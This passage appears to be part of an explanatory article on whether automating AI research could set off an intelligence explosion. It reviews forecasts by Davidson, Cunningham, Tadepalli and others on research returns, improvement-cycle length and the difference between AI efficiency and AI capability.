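In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned this kind of reasoning into probabilities. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, which included gains from larger computers, whereas the explosion would have to achieve the same progress through software alone.

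Other models let computing power grow too. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) linked several research sectors, so that an advance in one could help the others, and let higher economic output pay for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. An explosion could therefore happen even with a ratio below 1 for software, because slower feedback through hardware and the economy could make up the difference.

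### How much each new model speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues took a more direct approach in September 2026. Instead of assuming that AI systems can replace human researchers, they asked how much more research a company gets done when its model improves. They multiplied three quantities, and progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if the product is above 1:

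1. **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.
2. **The effect of a better model on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort when the model's capability rises by one point.
3. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They estimated this at 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points of capability.

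They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The first and third quantities multiply to 6.5, so progress accelerates only if each extra point makes research at least 15% (1 divided by 6.5) more productive.

Nobody has measured the second quantity properly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold.

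Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Speeding up engineers also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

However, the average gain per point can understate the recent gain. Suppose productivity grew 10% over the first eight points and 3.6-fold over the last eight. The total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 17% per point, enough for acceleration. The actual path is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing and that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon.

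An acceleration could also stop soon after it began, because AI might improve only some parts of AI development, particularly those where results are easy to check. If a system's computation is split equally between two processes, eliminating almost all of the computation in one only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

### The length of each improvement cycle

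The equation treats progress as continuous, so even a tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and install a better system before using it for research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this delay changes what the equation predicts.

In the faster case from the first table, the continuous equation reaches infinity after about 46 months. If improvements instead took effect only once every three months, and research started at the same pace, the AI would be about 800 times as efficient after 45 months as at the start. Its efficiency would still be growing at an accelerating rate, but it would never reach infinity, because only a finite number of cycles fit into a finite time.

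Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If they do, adding the same small amount in each cycle is sufficient. For example, if the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. But if the cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and growth never reaches infinity in finite time, however much each cycle achieves.

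The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years and then run on the faster machines themselves. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. However, a new generation of chips needs new manufacturing equipment, which can take many years to develop.

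Software cycles can be much shorter. An agent can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but this probably can't continue for long if the model itself stays the same, and training a new model takes months. Forethought suggested that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time by a factor of three and leave a factor of ten for improving the model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accepts that cycles could get considerably shorter but considers it very unlikely that their length could approach zero.

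The paper therefore predicts that growth will accelerate while machines take over the slow human steps, then settle at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the possible improvements run out. This might still not be safe, because even if automation made AI progress ten times faster and never accelerated it further, society would face ten years' worth of advances every year.

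The paper also warns against reading too much into early measurements. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is accelerating, but if that pattern continued, the total would not reach infinity in finite time. Whether an explosion happens depends on how returns and cycle lengths change later, which short-term measurements cannot show.

### More researchers or better ones

When A stands for efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests this may be a lower limit on progress, since a company could also make its AI more intelligent. But the equation may overstate progress, because many AI researchers might all lack the same essential skill.

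Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to address this second problem. He notes that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

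If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. In his main scenario, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks could make research at most about 6 times as productive, and on 90% of the tasks about 370 times. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over all of them. An explosion on a fixed stock of computers therefore has to meet two conditions:

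λ × η / β > 1  and  λ × μ / ((1 − σ) × β) > 1

Here A is a general level of AI technology, η (eta) is how quickly efficiency rises with A, and μ (mu) is how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. In this model, σ describes how easily one research task can replace another. If η is 1, the first condition is again that λ/β is above 1.

Tadepalli estimated the first expression at 1.07, because efficiency had grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold. For the second, he used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. That horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger computers, he estimated the second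 expression at 3.45.

The second estimate may be too high. Taken literally, the trend in time horizons implies that the share of AI research requiring people shrinks by about 92% a year, which seems too fast given how much people at OpenAI still decide. The calculation assumes that tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, and that a task's length determines whether an AI can do it. But deciding that a promising hypothesis is wrong may take a person only a minute and could still be hard for AI.

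Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations.

### What the forecasts inherit from science

A ratio measured on human research could be too low or too high for AI research. Suppose the record of a field gives a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.625, for a ratio of 0.8. If AI researchers avoided some of the losses from poor communication, their λ might be 0.7. The ratio would then be 1.12, and progress would accelerate. If they all tended to try the same ideas, their λ might be 0.4, and the ratio would be 0.64.

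An AI without the burden of knowledge would also face a lower β, but the historical ratio can't be used to estimate the size of any of these corrections.

The forecasts are also very sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest rates.

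Cunningham and colleagues' threshold depends just as strongly on this rate. They assume that efficiency triples each year, but also list published estimates from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If the tenfold figure is right and their other numbers stay the same, each point of capability needs to raise research productivity by only 7%, which is less than their rough estimate of 9%. If the figure is 1.5-fold, the threshold is 42%.

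Both the basic equation and Tadepalli's model leave out a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could matter even more. If the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is right, even favourable values of λ and β would not produce an explosion if the stock of computers stayed fixed.

AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how fast the companies' algorithms are improving, and on how the companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on how much any leading company spends running AI for its own research.
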